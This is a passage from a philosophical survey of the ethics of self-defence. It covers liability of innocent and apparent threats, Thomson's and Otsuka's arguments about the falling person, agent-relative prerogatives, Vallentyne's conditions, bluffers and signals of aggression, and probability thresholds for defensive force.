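David Clark objects more directly in *"As If": Reasonable Mistakes and Defensive Liability* (2026). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Quong's account covers only people who are mistaken about who has which rights, and that other reasonable mistakes can also make people liable.

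One such mistake is about whether an action endangers anyone. Suppose a demolition worker has checked an old building thoroughly and has excellent evidence that it is empty, but a woman is asleep inside. He is about to demolish it, and the only way to stop him in time is to shoot him. He assumes that nobody is in the building, not that anybody lacks a right to life, so on Quong's account he is not liable. Yet he is no more careful than the homeowner, and the woman is as innocent as the twin. If the homeowner loses her right through a blameless mistake, it seems arbitrary that the worker should keep his because he made a different kind of blameless mistake.

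Clark's other example of a mistake that the moral status account misses is a false belief that one has a lesser-evil justification. In this version of the trolley case, the engineer has excellent evidence that there are five people on the main track, but the track is empty. She turns the trolley towards the workman. She fully recognises his right not to be killed, but thinks that she may infringe it to save the five, and she may even plan to compensate his family. She therefore does not seem to be liable under the moral status account, even though killing him would save no one.

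Quong could accept both results and let the woman and the workman defend themselves under a prerogative. But then a passing stranger would normally not be permitted to help either of them, whereas the stranger may help the twin. It seems implausible that a stranger's permission to save an innocent person depends on which false belief the threatener holds.

He could instead give the words "as if" a broader meaning. The woman in the building has a right that the worker not press the button, and the worker acts as if nobody had such a right. The engineer acts as if the workman had no right against being killed when nobody else's life is in danger. On this reading both the worker and the engineer are liable. But the careful driver whose car is about to kill the pedestrian could also be said to act as if the pedestrian had no right against it, and so could the woman who answers the wired telephone.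 Quong's account would then lose the contrast that made it attractive.

Clark goes further and argues that the most plausible understanding of "as if" best supports Thomson's causal account, on which merely posing the threat is enough for liability. One might reach that conclusion by taking the test to be whether what a person does to others could be permissible only if they had no right against it. Her state of mind is then irrelevant. The woman falling down the well is about to crush you, and that too would be permissible only if you had no right that she not do so. Quong can reply that treating someone in a certain way requires doing something, and the falling woman is not doing anything. But the woman with the telephone does act when she answers it, so he would still need another reason to say that she keeps her right to life.

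## Innocent threats and the view that posing a threat is enough

The woman falling down the well comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though later philosophers added the wind. Unless you vaporise her with your ray gun, her fall will kill you and she will survive. She is not liable under the culpability account, the responsibility account or Quong's account, yet many people think you may fire.

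Thomson also thinks you may kill the woman to save yourself, on the grounds that the woman has no right that you not kill her. Otsuka holds that the woman keeps this right and that you may not kill her to save yourself. McMahan (2018) defends the same view in *Nonresponsible Killers*. Quong agrees that she keeps her right but thinks you may kill her anyway.

### How Thomson reaches a permission to kill

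Thomson gets to the falling person by changing the case of the driver who hates you. In the first variation, a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. The driver is not at fault, but Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck. In the second, nobody is attacking you. You are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a very heavy man off the cliff above. Unless you shift your awning, he will crush you and survive. Shifting it will deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson thinks you may shift it, and that you could do so even if the wind had pushed him. If she is right, neither the driver's malice nor the fact that he is attacking you is what justifies killing him.

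All these people will kill you unless you kill them, but Thomson denies that this is enough. Once you aim your gun at the truck, the hateful driver can say the same of you, and he may not shoot back. She therefore brings in your rights. Applied to the woman in the well, the argument goes as follows:

1. The woman has no right to kill you.
2. You therefore have a right that she not kill you.
3. If she lands on you and kills you, she will violate that right.
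4. She will kill you unless you kill her.
5. She therefore has no right that you not kill her.
6. You may therefore kill her.

The move from the first claim to the second uses Hohfeld's distinction between claims and liberties. The woman has no liberty to kill you, so she owes you a duty not to kill you, and you have the matching right. Most people already accept the move to the fifth claim for the hateful driver, who has no right that you not use your gun on him because he is about to violate your right not to be killed. Some people think only someone at fault can forfeit a right. Thomson replies that the question is whether the woman has the right, not whether "forfeit" is the proper word for how she came to lack it.

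Someone might also doubt the fourth claim, arguing that the fall, not the woman, will kill you. Thomson points out that if a piano falls off a roof onto a man, we can say that the piano killed him, even though it did not attack him.

The third claim is the hardest to accept. Thomson supports it partly by arguing that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on whether the person doing it is at fault. For example, a man buys what he thinks is poison, meaning to kill his dying wife, but it is the only cure for her illness. He is wicked, but it is surely permissible for him to give it to her. If someone can be at fault for doing something permissible, it is easier to believe that a faultless person can do something impermissible, as the drugged driver would if he ran you over. But the falling woman is not doing anything, so she performs no act that could be impermissible.

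Thomson argues that violating a right does not require agency either, relying on an observation by Frances Kamm. If the falling man could steer, he would have to steer away from you even at some sacrifice to himself, and he would have to sacrifice more than a stranger would have to sacrifice to save you. Thomson thinks this is easy to explain if the man would violate your right by landing on you. But a duty to steer, held only by people who can, would explain it just as well. That leaves open whether someone who can't steer violates your right by landing on you.

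Thomson knows that many readers will find it merely excusable to kill the falling man. She suspects that this is because they deny that he would violate a right, which she takes to support her account. She expects the same readers to say that he may fight back and that a stranger may not help you. In her view, you may kill him, he may not resist and a stranger may help you, all for the same reason: he is about to violate your right. People who disagree with her about the falling man may well accept this connection, but accepting it gives them no reason to accept the third claim.

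### Stones, babies and blocked escape routes

A falling stone has no right to kill you either. If lacking that right were enough to give the stone a duty not to kill you, it would violate your right by landing on you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan, Otsuka, Noam Zohar and David Rodin have all raised this objection. Thomson's piano, for example, killed a man, but nobody would say that it violated his rights.

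The encyclopedia credits Kamm with a reply that restricts the argument to moral agents. Anyone who thinks the falling woman has a right not to be killed must already think she differs from a stone, and if only moral agents have rights, the difference is that she is a moral agent. It also seems possible to fail in a duty without doing anything. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have broken your promise, even if you had no control over forgetting.

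This reply answers the objection about stones but raises a problem about babies. A newborn baby is not a moral agent, so if the wind blew one down the well, it could no more violate your right than a stone could. But the baby surely has a right not to be killed. You would then be allowed to kill a falling adult but not a falling baby, although both would endanger you in the same way. The comparison with the forgotten lunch is not very close either, because the friend made a promise and could have written it down, whereas the woman could do nothing about the wind.

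Frowe's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is harder to answer. Suppose you are escaping from a fire and someone maliciously blocks the only way out. He is plausibly liable to defensive force. If so, he must be violating one of your rights, and if violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, someone who blocks the exit innocently must be violating it too. But Thomson does not think you may kill innocent people who are in your way. In one of her cases, a villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that can hold just one person. Someone is already on it and will fall to his death if you run across. Thomson thinks you plainly may not cross.

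Thomson could say that the villain, not the man on the bridge, is going to kill you. That is true, but the malicious man at the fire exit is not going to kill you either. She might instead say that you have a right against malicious obstruction but not against innocent obstruction. Then fault would help determine whether someone violates your rights, and it would be hard to see why fault should matter for people who block exits but not for people who fall down wells.

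### Otsuka's comparison with bystanders

Otsuka starts from what most people believe about bystanders and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. You may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life, at least if you would have to start a lethal chain of events and not merely redirect one.
2. The falling woman is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, and no other difference between them makes it easier to justify killing her.
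3. You therefore may not kill the falling woman to save your own life.

McMahan published much the same argument independently in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994). He allows a possible exception if the innocent person would unavoidably die soon anyway.

Otsuka supports the second premise with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill you unless you destroy it with a grenade. In the first version, an innocent person is lying beside the track, and the blast would kill him. Otsuka thinks you may not throw the grenade. In the second version, the same person is trapped inside the trolley. Otsuka does not see how moving him a short distance could make killing him permissible. And if you may not destroy a trolley with a person in it, he does not see how you may vaporise a person who is herself hurtling towards you.

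Thomson also denies that you may blow up a trolley if that would kill someone standing next to the track, so she accepts the first premise. She has to reject the second, because in her view the falling woman will violate your right and the bystander will not. She could add that the trolley, not its passenger, is going to kill you. But suppose somebody had tied the passenger to the front of the trolley, so that his body would hit you first. On Thomson's reasoning, he would then seem to be about to kill you, and he would have lost his right to life because somebody moved him a few feet. This is hard to believe, and it is the best evidence for Otsuka's view that what matters is whether people are responsible, not where their bodies are.

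Frowe thinks it is often permissible to kill an innocent threat, and she too rejects the second premise. Her first reason comes from Warren Quinn, who distinguished harming people to make use of them from harming them to remove an obstacle or difficulty they present. You would be saved if the falling woman vanished, but you would be no safer if the passer-by you want to use as a shield did. Frowe defines bystanders as people who do not endanger you at all. You could therefore gain from killing them only by using them, which she thinks makes killing them worse than killing an innocent threat.

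McMahan replies that this is a point about how to use the word "bystander". He restates the argument with a case in which nobody is used. A murderer is about to shoot you, and an innocent woman is standing in front of him. Your gun is too weak to shoot through her, so you would have to shoot her out of the way before shooting him. You would be killing her to remove an obstacle, just as you would be killing the falling woman. McMahan thinks killing the woman in front of the murderer would clearly be wrong.

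According to McMahan, Frowe's answer is that the falling woman is going to kill you and the woman in front of the murderer is not. Frowe holds that people who will otherwise kill someone have an enforceable duty to bear costs to avoid it, and that this duty is stronger than any that people have merely because they are in the way. This fits Kamm's observation about the falling man who can steer, but the duty may not extend to giving up one's life. Kamm herself was unsure how large a cost he would have to bear, since death is arguably different from a minor injury. Unless the falling woman's duty requires her to die to spare you, the greater strength of her duty compared with a bystander's does not show that you may kill her.

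### Killing the falling person and refusing to save her

Frowe also compares the ray gun with gentler ways of surviving. Suppose the well is wide enough for you to step aside, but the woman will hit the ground and die if you do. Surely you may step aside. You may also get under a shield lying in the well, or stay under it if you are already there. In a case Frowe takes from Otsuka, you are holding a flagpole upright, and the woman will land on it unless you lower it. Frowe thinks that all of these would be killings and that none differs morally from firing the ray gun, so if you may step aside, you may also fire.

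McMahan denies that they are killings. If you step aside, you let the woman die by refusing to let her use your body as a cushion. He then imagines that she has jumped down the well on purpose, hoping to crush you and survive, but hasn't noticed your flagpole. If you keep holding it, you haven't killed her, because she has accidentally killed herself. McMahan thinks the same holds when the wind blows her down the well, and that people find these cases easy because nobody has to give up his own life to save someone else. Vaporising her is different because you would be attacking her, not just withholding help.

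McMahan seems right about stepping aside, and his reply also raises a doubt about Thomson's awning example. Sliding an awning over yourself is much more like getting under a shield than like firing a ray gun. If getting under a shield only lets the falling person die, perhaps shifting the awning does too. In that case, you could be permitted to shift it even if the heavy man keeps all his rights. People who feel sure about the awning may therefore be less sure about the ray gun. Only the ray gun case clearly tests whether an innocent threat has lost a right.

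### Attackers who are deluded, drugged or very young

Thomson modelled her drugged driver on a case of George Fletcher's in which your companion in a lift goes berserk and attacks you with a knife. On Thomson's account, you may kill him if you have to, a stranger may do it for you, and he may not fight back. Her account therefore clearly permits a police officer who sees a deluded man attacking somebody to shoot him, while the culpability and responsibility accounts do not clearly permit it.

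The argument from bystanders has the opposite result. The blog post *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* explains how Otsuka extends it step by step to "innocent aggressors", such as someone under mind control or whose drink was spiked with a powerful drug. They intend to kill you but are not responsible for that intention, so Otsuka thinks you may not kill them. The post calls this conclusion surprising and counterintuitive.

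McMahan tests the view on child soldiers. Their kidnappers have brutalised and indoctrinated them, lied to them about their enemy and given them drugs that weaken their inhibitions about killing. One child, about twelve years old, will kill a soldier fighting in a just war unless the soldier kills him first. McMahan admits that common sense and traditional just war theory both permit the soldier to shoot, and he shares the intuition that killing an innocent threat is permissible. He thinks the intuition comes from confusing what is permissible with what is excusable, and from extending to innocent threats a judgement about culpable attackers, who are far more common.

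These mistakes probably don't explain all of it. Suppose another soldier could jam the first soldier's rifle from a distance. If shooting the boy were wrong but excusable, she would have a reason to jam it, because we normally have a reason to stop people from wrongly killing children. Most people would think that she should not jam it. They seem to believe that the first soldier is permitted to defend himself, not just that he would be excused for doing so.

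Someone could separate these attackers from the falling woman by holding that violating a right takes agency but not responsibility. The deluded man in the lift is acting on his intentions, even if he is not responsible for them, so he would be liable, while the woman in the well would keep her rights. Thomson expects more people to resist her conclusion about the falling man than about the drugged driver, so this position may be close to what many people think. But a bear also acts when it attacks a hiker, and bears do not violate rights. A defender of the position would have to say what a psychotic man has in common with ordinary wrongdoers that a bear lacks, without saying that he is responsible for what he does.

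Many people with a mental illness are as responsible as anybody else, and others are partly responsible, so we can't tell from a diagnosis alone whether an attacker is an innocent threat. Defenders also usually have options other than killing. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that a defender must accept an equal share of the harm or risk from a non-culpable threat if doing so lets both people survive, and that this obligation weakens as the attacker's culpability increases. If you could get out of the lift alive by breaking your companion's arm and suffering a broken arm yourself, Ford's principle would require you to do that rather than kill him.

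### A permission to prefer your own life

On the third view, neither the woman nor the man in the lift has lost any rights, but you may give your own life extra weight and kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the view's two best-known defenders differ. Quong treats this agent-relative prerogative as a justification separate from liability and lesser evil. Seth Lazar, who writes mainly about defending other people, thinks we owe it to those close to us to give their interests extra weight, and that this weight affects which outcome counts as the lesser evil.

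The extra weight a person may give to a loved one's life is not enough on its own, because it could also justify killing a bystander. Suppose a mother at the top of the well may kill the falling woman to save her son because she may count his life as much as the lives of five strangers. If saving five strangers justifies turning a trolley onto one workman, she could also turn a trolley onto a workman to save her son. Lazar and Quong therefore both add principles that protect at least some bystanders.

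Quong's main principle is that you may not save yourself by making use of a body or a space to which someone else has a rightful claim. If you vaporise the falling woman, you don't use her body or the space she occupies, but you do use a passer-by's body if you make him your shield. In another of Thomson's cases, a subway train is coming towards you, and somebody is already in a small alcove in the wall. You could save yourself by forcing your way in and crushing him, but you would be using his space.

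The man does not own the alcove, so Quong has to explain why the man has a claim to it. According to Otsuka, Quong compares him to Betty, who is picnicking in a public park. Albert may not move her just because he wants a better view of the lake, even though she does not own the spot and got there first more or less by chance. Quong thinks your own claims matter too. Suppose a meteor is about to hit you and you can survive only in your one-person car, but someone has put a stranger in it against his will. Quong thinks you may pull the stranger out, even though he will die, because the car is yours.

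Otsuka is unsure about the car case and rejects Quong's explanation of the alcove case. Crushing a two-year-old in the alcove would be at least as wrong as crushing the man, yet Quong bases claims to space on our being self-directing agents, and a two-year-old is barely one. Otsuka also doubts that arriving first gives anyone more than an equal chance. If a life ring drifts towards two swimmers after a shipwreck, the nearer one can't keep it just by grabbing it, because the other may insist on a coin toss. Otsuka thinks the same about the alcove, but he is reluctant to say that you may crush the man in it even if you win the toss. He concludes that the man is protected by a right over his own body, not by a claim to the space. Vaporising the woman in the well would infringe the same right.

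Otsuka's reply is persuasive about the alcove. Quong could drop the appeal to space and limit the prerogative to people who will otherwise kill you. But Thomson's question about the baby in the dungeon applies here too, since she sees no rationale for exactly this limit.

The principle about bodies and space may also protect too few people. In another of McMahan's cases, you can shoot a murderer who is about to kill you, but the bullet will pass through him and kill an innocent woman standing behind him. You don't use her or the place where she stands. McMahan thinks an impartial stranger obviously may not fire, but he leaves open that you might have an agent-relative permission to fire. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for you to fire too needs a further limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Frowe's *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* (2026) for criticism of the limits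 that defenders of the prerogative have proposed. Frowe had already rejected the prerogative as a justification for killing innocent threats, and McMahan agrees with her.

The prerogative also lets the woman defend herself against you, so if she has a ray gun too, each of you may fire, and whoever fires first will survive. Some people will think this is right for a tragic accident in which neither person has done anything wrong. It is less attractive in the lift case, where the prerogative would allow the deluded man to keep stabbing you once you began to defend yourself with lethal force.

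The prerogative does not let a stranger at the top of the well intervene. Thomson considers the idea that a third party should not choose between two faultless people, and asks why this should stop the stranger from intervening if it does not stop you from defending yourself. A defender of the prerogative can answer that you may be partial to yourself, while the stranger has no reason to be partial to you.

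You might be able to lend the stranger your permission by asking for help. People often authorise others to act for them, and it would be odd if you could fire the ray gun but could not ask someone with a steadier hand to do it. But the falling woman could ask for help too. If a request is enough, the stranger may kill either of you, depending on whose request she accepts, and a crowd of strangers could take sides and begin killing one another. If a request is not enough, people who are too weak or too badly armed to defend themselves have a permission they cannot use.

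### Vallentyne's conditions

Peter Vallentyne tries to explain why the victim may fight back without treating innocent threats like either murderers or bystanders. In *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, he says that a person intrudes on your right whenever she fails to meet its conditions without your permission, whether or not she chose to do anything. The falling woman intrudes on your right not to be killed but does not violate it, because her fall is neither permissible nor impermissible. So Vallentyne rejects Thomson's third claim. He also rejects Otsuka's second premise, since a bystander is just as innocent but does not intrude on anyone's rights.

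Vallentyne holds that you do not wrong a non-culpable person by using force against her if you meet these conditions:

- Harm reduction: the force lowers the harm that you can expect from intrusions on your rights, leaving out harm that others justly impose on you and harm for which the intruder will compensate you.
- Necessity: no other option would protect you at least as well, infringe nobody else's rights and be better for her.
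- Proportionality: the harm to her is within a limit that depends partly on how far she is responsible for the harm she would do to you.

The limit is easiest to see in one of his examples. A man is about to turn on a light, and he could not have known that the switch will set off a bomb and do you 10 units of harm. You have these options, none of which infringes anyone else's rights:

| What you do | Harm to him | Harm to you | Total |
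|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Use severe force | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Use mild force | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Since the man is not responsible for the harm, you may do no more to him than he would suffer under an option with the lowest total harm. Mild force has the lowest total, 3 units, of which he would suffer 2. You may therefore use mild force but not severe force, even though severe force would spare you the last unit of harm. If mild force were not available, the other two options would tie at 10, and you could use severe force. The options in the well case also tie if you and the woman would lose equally much by dying, so in that case you may kill her.

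If the man were fully responsible for the 10 units of harm, though not culpable for acting wrongly, Vallentyne would add them to the lowest total. Any option with a total of up to 13 would then set the limit, and severe force would be proportionate. He has no compelling argument for adding exactly 10 units rather than half or three times as many. He defends the full amount as the most natural choice, with fairly plausible results.

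One result is much less plausible, because Vallentyne measures harm by the long-term wellbeing a person loses. Suppose that you are old and would lose ten good years by dying, while the woman would lose fifty. The total harm is then 10 if you let her land on you and 50 if you vaporise her. Letting her land on you has the lowest total and does her no harm, so the limit on harm to her is zero. Vallentyne offers his conditions only as sufficient, so you might have some other justification for vaporising her. But he hopes to make them necessary by adding rules about culpable people and about harm to others, and neither would help you here. It seems wrong that an old man should have less right than a young one to defend himself against the same falling person.

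Vallentyne also accepts that you may use force long before anyone endangers you. He sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90 per cent likely to attack you in two minutes and someone who is 90 per cent likely to do it in two years, although you will usually have gentler options in the second case. On his view, proportionality depends on the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If being killed is a harm of 100 units, a 1 per cent chance of it counts as 1 unit, and force that does 1 unit of harm could be proportionate. This view could expose people with a mental illness to force because of what they might do years later, even though they have done nothing yet and would not be responsible if they did it.

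His later draft, *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators*, extends the theory to third parties. The victim's consent can authorise a stranger to defend him, so the police officer may shoot the deluded man if the conditions hold. This is an advantage over the prerogative, which belongs only to the victim and people close to him.

In the same draft, Vallentyne points out a mistake in his earlier conditions, which count only harm from unjust intrusions. If you act justly when you fire at the falling woman, the harm you do her does not count, so under these conditions she has no right to defend herself. He thinks she does have this right, and he proposes also counting harm from just intrusions when it is done to people who intrude without making any choice. He concedes this may look ad hoc. The change would still leave the man at the light switch, who did make a choice,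 without a right to resist, although he is no more responsible for the danger than she is.

Vallentyne also admits that he does not know what to say about several innocent intruders at once. His limit compares you with one person at a time, so it doesn't rule out killing a large number of blameless people, as long as killing each one is proportionate. He considers giving people a further right not to be harmed when the total harm would be too great relative to the defender's benefit, but he has not worked this out. Thomson's account has the same gap, because each person about to fall on you lacks a right not to be killed with your ray gun, however many others are falling too.

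## People wrongly taken for attackers

Unlike the woman in the well, who will kill you if you do nothing, an apparent threatener won't hurt you, but you have good reason to think he will. The innocent twin and the prankster who points a toy gun at a stranger are both examples. Most people judge the twin and the prankster very differently if a frightened defender shoots them.

Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia as she walks home in the dark, stopping when she stops. When she turns down an alley, he rushes at her, so she tases him. He only meant to scare her. In the second, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her. She knows that if this is true, she can survive only by disabling him before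 he attacks. When Alishan comes up to shake hands, she tases him, but the source was wrong.

Both women act on good evidence, and the dignitary's may be better. Yet most people think she wrongs Alishan and owes him an apology and compensation, while Alex has no grounds for complaint. The strength of the evidence can't explain this difference, so it probably comes from what Alex did.

### If only the facts count

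The simplest view is that neither man has lost any rights. On the usual accounts, people are liable only to force that is necessary to stop a threat they are responsible for and proportionate to that threat. Dahlia's taser stopped no threat, because Alex was not going to hurt her. She therefore violated his rights, and her evidence gives her at most an excuse.

This seems correct about Alishan and the twin but hard to accept about Alex. If he has kept all his rights, Dahlia owes him compensation. He might even be entitled to break her arm to stop her from using the taser, since she is about to violate his right. It would be strange if a man could frighten a woman into defending herself and then injure her for doing so. Someone who holds the simple view could say that Alex may not fight back because he is to blame for her mistake, but that would mean he has lost the permission to enforce his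 right.

Steinhoff also complains, more generally, that justified self-defence becomes practically impossible if justification depends only on the facts. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, replies that this complaint applies as much to Steinhoff's own theory. It also seems possible to be justified without knowing it, just as a person can be right about the time without knowing whether her watch works. The complaint is more persuasive as a version of the earlier worry that defenders get no guidance from facts they cannot know.

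### Bluffers who become liable

Many theorists say instead that Alex and the prankster lose their right. Their theories do not obviously allow this, because neither person poses a threat, so some theorists add a clause. Quong's account already covers a villain who wrongly believes his gun is loaded, but not the prankster, who knows his gun is a toy. In a footnote, Quong adds that people can also become liable by being responsible for others' reasonable belief that they are about to violate someone's rights. McMahan stipulates that a defender does not become liable by attacking someone who is fully responsible for seeming to pose a wrongful threat. As Bolinger points out, neither says much about why causing a false belief should make a person lose such an important right.

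According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan and Frowe argue that the bluffer is liable because he culpably created a situation in which somebody must suffer harm once the defender responds. It then seems fairer for the harm to fall on him than on her. But until she responds, nobody has to suffer harm, because the bluffer could put down his toy. Harm becomes unavoidable only because she decides to shoot, so unavoidable harm cannot explain why he had no right against that decision. It better explains why he may not shoot her first, which is roughly what McMahan's stipulation covers.

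In *The Bluff* (2017), Ferzan argues that the deception itself makes the bluffer liable. On her view, if you culpably make someone believe that you have forfeited a right, you lose it to the same extent as if you really had. The same goes for normative powers such as consent. Insincere promises seem to work this way too, since a man who promises to repay a loan without meaning to still owes the money. As with real attackers, Ferzan's underlying concern is that people should not profit from a "land grab". The bluffer wants his victim to take his threat seriously when he is frightening her, but doesn't want to be treated as a real attacker when she defends herself.

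One advantage of Ferzan's view is that it limits who may shoot the prankster. A security guard who knows that the gun is a toy would plainly wrong him by shooting, and on this view he keeps his right against her because he hasn't deceived her. The view also fills a gap in Ferzan's general theory, which holds that attackers forfeit their rights only towards people who know that they must use force. Nobody can know this about a bluffer, because force against a bluffer isn't actually necessary.

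However, the comparison with promising is weaker than it looks. Someone who only pretends to promise is still bound, because communicating a promise is what makes it binding. But attackers don't lose their rights by communicating that they are attacking, since a silent, hidden sniper loses his right just as a man who shouts threats does. So it isn't obvious that pretending to attack should have the same effect as attacking.

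The size of the loss is also troubling. A teenager who frightens a stranger with a toy gun has done something cruel and stupid, but on Ferzan's view he loses as much protection as a murderer would. Ferzan can reply that the teenager knew what he was making the stranger believe. The view still protects a six-year-old who points the same toy without understanding the danger, since the child is not culpable.

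### A right without the usual benefits

Clark holds that two kinds of harmless attacker, a bluffer with an unloaded weapon and a would-be killer whose gun has jammed, keep their right not to be harmed and so are not liable to harm. But they forfeit what he calls the "perks" of the right: complaint, compensation, permission to fight back, and a claim to other people's defensive help.

This fits the mixed reaction that many people have to Alex. Dahlia used force she didn't need to use, and it would have been better if she had known that. Yet Alex seems to be in no position to demand anything from her. Clark also has less to explain than Ferzan. It is hard to see how someone could lose his right to life because of a toy gun, but easier to see how he could lose his standing to complain about a predictable response. A man who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre as a joke surely keeps his right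 not to be knocked down, but he can hardly complain if somebody knocks him down on the way to the exit.

The main worry is that the right Clark leaves the bluffer is almost empty, since he can't complain, claim compensation, resist or call for help. Clark can answer that other people still owe him a duty. If Dahlia finds out in time that Alex is harmless, she must put the taser away, and if the security guard finds out that the prankster is harmless, she must not shoot. But Ferzan can say the same, because neither woman would then be under the false impression that, on Ferzan's view, makes the bluffer lose his right. The surviving right therefore makes less practical difference than one might expect.

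It is harder to accept that the prankster loses his claim to help. Suppose his sister knows that the gun is a toy and can save him only by knocking the defender's arm aside, which will bruise it. She should surely do it. Clark could say that others may still help someone who has lost a claim to help. But the sister needs a justification for hurting the defender, who is blameless. The obvious one is that the defender is about to kill someone who has a right not to be killed. If the sister may appeal to that right, her brother has not lost all the protection it gives him. A lesser-evil justification might be enough for a bruise, but not for a serious injury.

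### Signals of aggression

Alex and the prankster meant to frighten people, but many people seem dangerous without meaning to. In another of Bolinger's cases, Dodge is walking alone through a parking garage one evening when she notices a man called Aston behind her. He is taking the shortest route to his own car, which is just past hers, so he stays behind her all the way. When she stops at her car to find her keys, he walks faster, straight towards her, and she uses her taser on him when he is an arm's length away.

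On Ferzan's account, people lose their right only if they are aware of the risk they are creating, so Aston keeps his if he never noticed how he looked. Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jørgensen, thinks he may have lost it. In *Rewriting rights*, Jørgensen (2025) treats promising, consenting and attacking as ways people "rewrite" their rights, and calls uncertainty about whether they have done so "normative opacity". Even people who follow their evidence responsibly will make mistakes, and these will injure women and Black men disproportionately often. Jørgensen compares the problem to safe driving, where people have to coordinate to control the risks they pose to each other.

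The 2020 paper gives the argument for self-defence in more detail. Defenders can err by failing to stop a real attack or by hurting somebody harmless. People who care a lot about not hurting the harmless will hesitate, and so run more risk from attackers than people who care little and use force early. Without a common rule, people are safer the less they respect others' rights, and everyone has an incentive to shoot sooner. The mistakes also fall most heavily on groups that other people find suspicious.

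Bolinger thinks this distribution of risk is unjust and gives two arguments for a duty to correct it. One is that the members of a community create the risk together, so they have to act together to reduce it. The other is that the state has to secure everyone's rights. On either argument, a rule can help only if defenders can usually tell when it applies to them and harmless people can predict what will make them look like attackers.

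A rule that simply told defenders to follow their evidence would fail on both counts. Alishan could not have known what the source would say about him. Frightened people also rely on rough shortcuts, so they cannot tell whether an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would use force. Bolinger therefore proposes a rule about observable signals, such as aiming a weapon at someone or stalking them. On this proposal, a mistaken defender does not wrong a harmless person if these conditions hold:

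- He gave a signal of aggression, and she acted in response to it.
- She made a reasonable effort to find out more and had no evidence that undermined the signal.
- It is public knowledge that this behaviour counts as a signal, and people can typically avoid it without undue cost.
- The force would have been permissible if the threat had been real.

Alex gave such a signal, while Alishan only held out his hand. Aston did not mean to signal anything, but he could have waited or taken another route. Bolinger thinks it reasonable to expect a man to know how it looks to follow a lone woman through a garage. Dodge therefore does not wrong Aston. Bolinger calls people in Aston's position "vulnerable" instead of liable, because they have no right against the force but might still be permitted to resist it.

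Some people lose their protection without even being careless. A villain might threaten to kill a man's family unless he points a gun at a stranger, or a visitor from an isolated community that has never seen guns might point one at somebody in Boston. Bolinger accepts that both lose their protection against a defender who cannot tell that they are harmless. Defenders can't see motives, so signals would be useless if a hidden excuse could cancel them.

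This is a good reason not to blame or punish the defender, but a weaker reason to think that the coerced man has no right against being shot. A community could tell defenders to act on signals, and could use public funds to compensate the harmless people they injure. That seems to spread the burden more fairly than leaving it with a man whose family was held hostage. Bolinger mentions compensation mainly as a fallback, in case no rule can distribute the risk fairly. Clark's idea that someone can lose some benefits of a right and keep others may be more useful here than it was for bluffers, because it would let the coerced man lose his complaint against the defender but keep a claim to compensation from everyone else.

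### How sure a defender has to be

Van der Vossen's *Uncertain Rights against Defense* begins with a case in which a wild-eyed stranger points a gun at you and you reach for yours. You don't know whether the stranger's gun is real, so if people's rights depend on the facts, you are uncertain about the stranger's rights as well as their intentions. An attack is at least very likely here, whereas many warnings, even from a reliable source, give much less reason to expect one.

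Suppose that one in 1,000 people entering a building is an attacker, and that a detector at the door flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, 100 are attackers, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless people. Only about 9 per cent of the 1,098 people flagged are attackers, so a guard who shot everyone flagged would kill about ten harmless people for every attacker.

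How high would the probability have to be? Suppose the guard can only kill the person or do nothing, and that an attacker will kill one innocent person unless she kills him first. Let p be the probability that he is an attacker. Count failing to save one innocent person as a loss of 1, and killing an innocent person as a loss of w. If she does nothing, the expected loss is p. If she kills him, it is w(1 − p). Killing him is therefore better only if

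p > w(1 − p), or in other words p > w/(1 + w).

If the two losses are equal, w is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 90.9 per cent, far above the detector's 9 per cent. Adding a second, independent detector of the same quality would still fall just short. It would flag about 98 of the 99 remaining attackers and about 10 of the 999 harmless people, which raises the probability to 90.8 per cent.

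The model assumes that force always works. If a shot had only a 50 per cent chance of saving the victim, the threshold would rise to 10/10.5, or about 95 per cent. The model also gives no weight to the attacker's own death, and counting it would also raise the threshold. If an attacker would kill five people, the threshold falls to 10/15, or 67 per cent, and if he would kill a thousand, it falls to about 1 per cent. Under the model, the guard could then kill someone who is almost certainly harmless. Perhaps she could justify this as the lesser evil, but not by claiming that he was probably liable.

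The guard will also usually have other options, such as shouting a warning, locking a door or searching the person. A 95 per cent probability that someone is an attacker doesn't justify killing them if the guard could find out for certain by looking for ten seconds.

The model also leaves out why the harmless people look dangerous. The value of w may reasonably be lower if most false alarms come from pranksters than if they come from people like Alishan, but the guard would then need to know why people trigger false alarms as well as how often. Even a very high probability would not answer Bolinger's objection, since the dignitary may have been more than 91 per cent sure about Alishan and still wronged him. The formula can help a defender decide what to do, but she can't use it to work out whose rights she will violate if she is wrong. Steinhoff connects the two questions by treating some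 limits on defensive force as precautions against violating the rights of innocent people.

Patrick Tomlin and Seth Lazar have both worked on how to adapt moral principles to such uncertainty. In *Subjective Proportionality* (2019), Tomlin argues against the idea that a defender should compare the harm she expects to inflict with the harm she expects to prevent. An invented example shows one problem with this idea. Suppose you may do an attacker up to twice as much harm as he threatens, and the man running towards you is equally likely to be a murderer or a jogger. If you kill him, you inflict one death and prevent half a death on average, which is just within the limit. But that limit applies only to attackers, and there is an even chance that he is a jogger. The formula above avoids this mistake by giving an innocent person's death its own weight.

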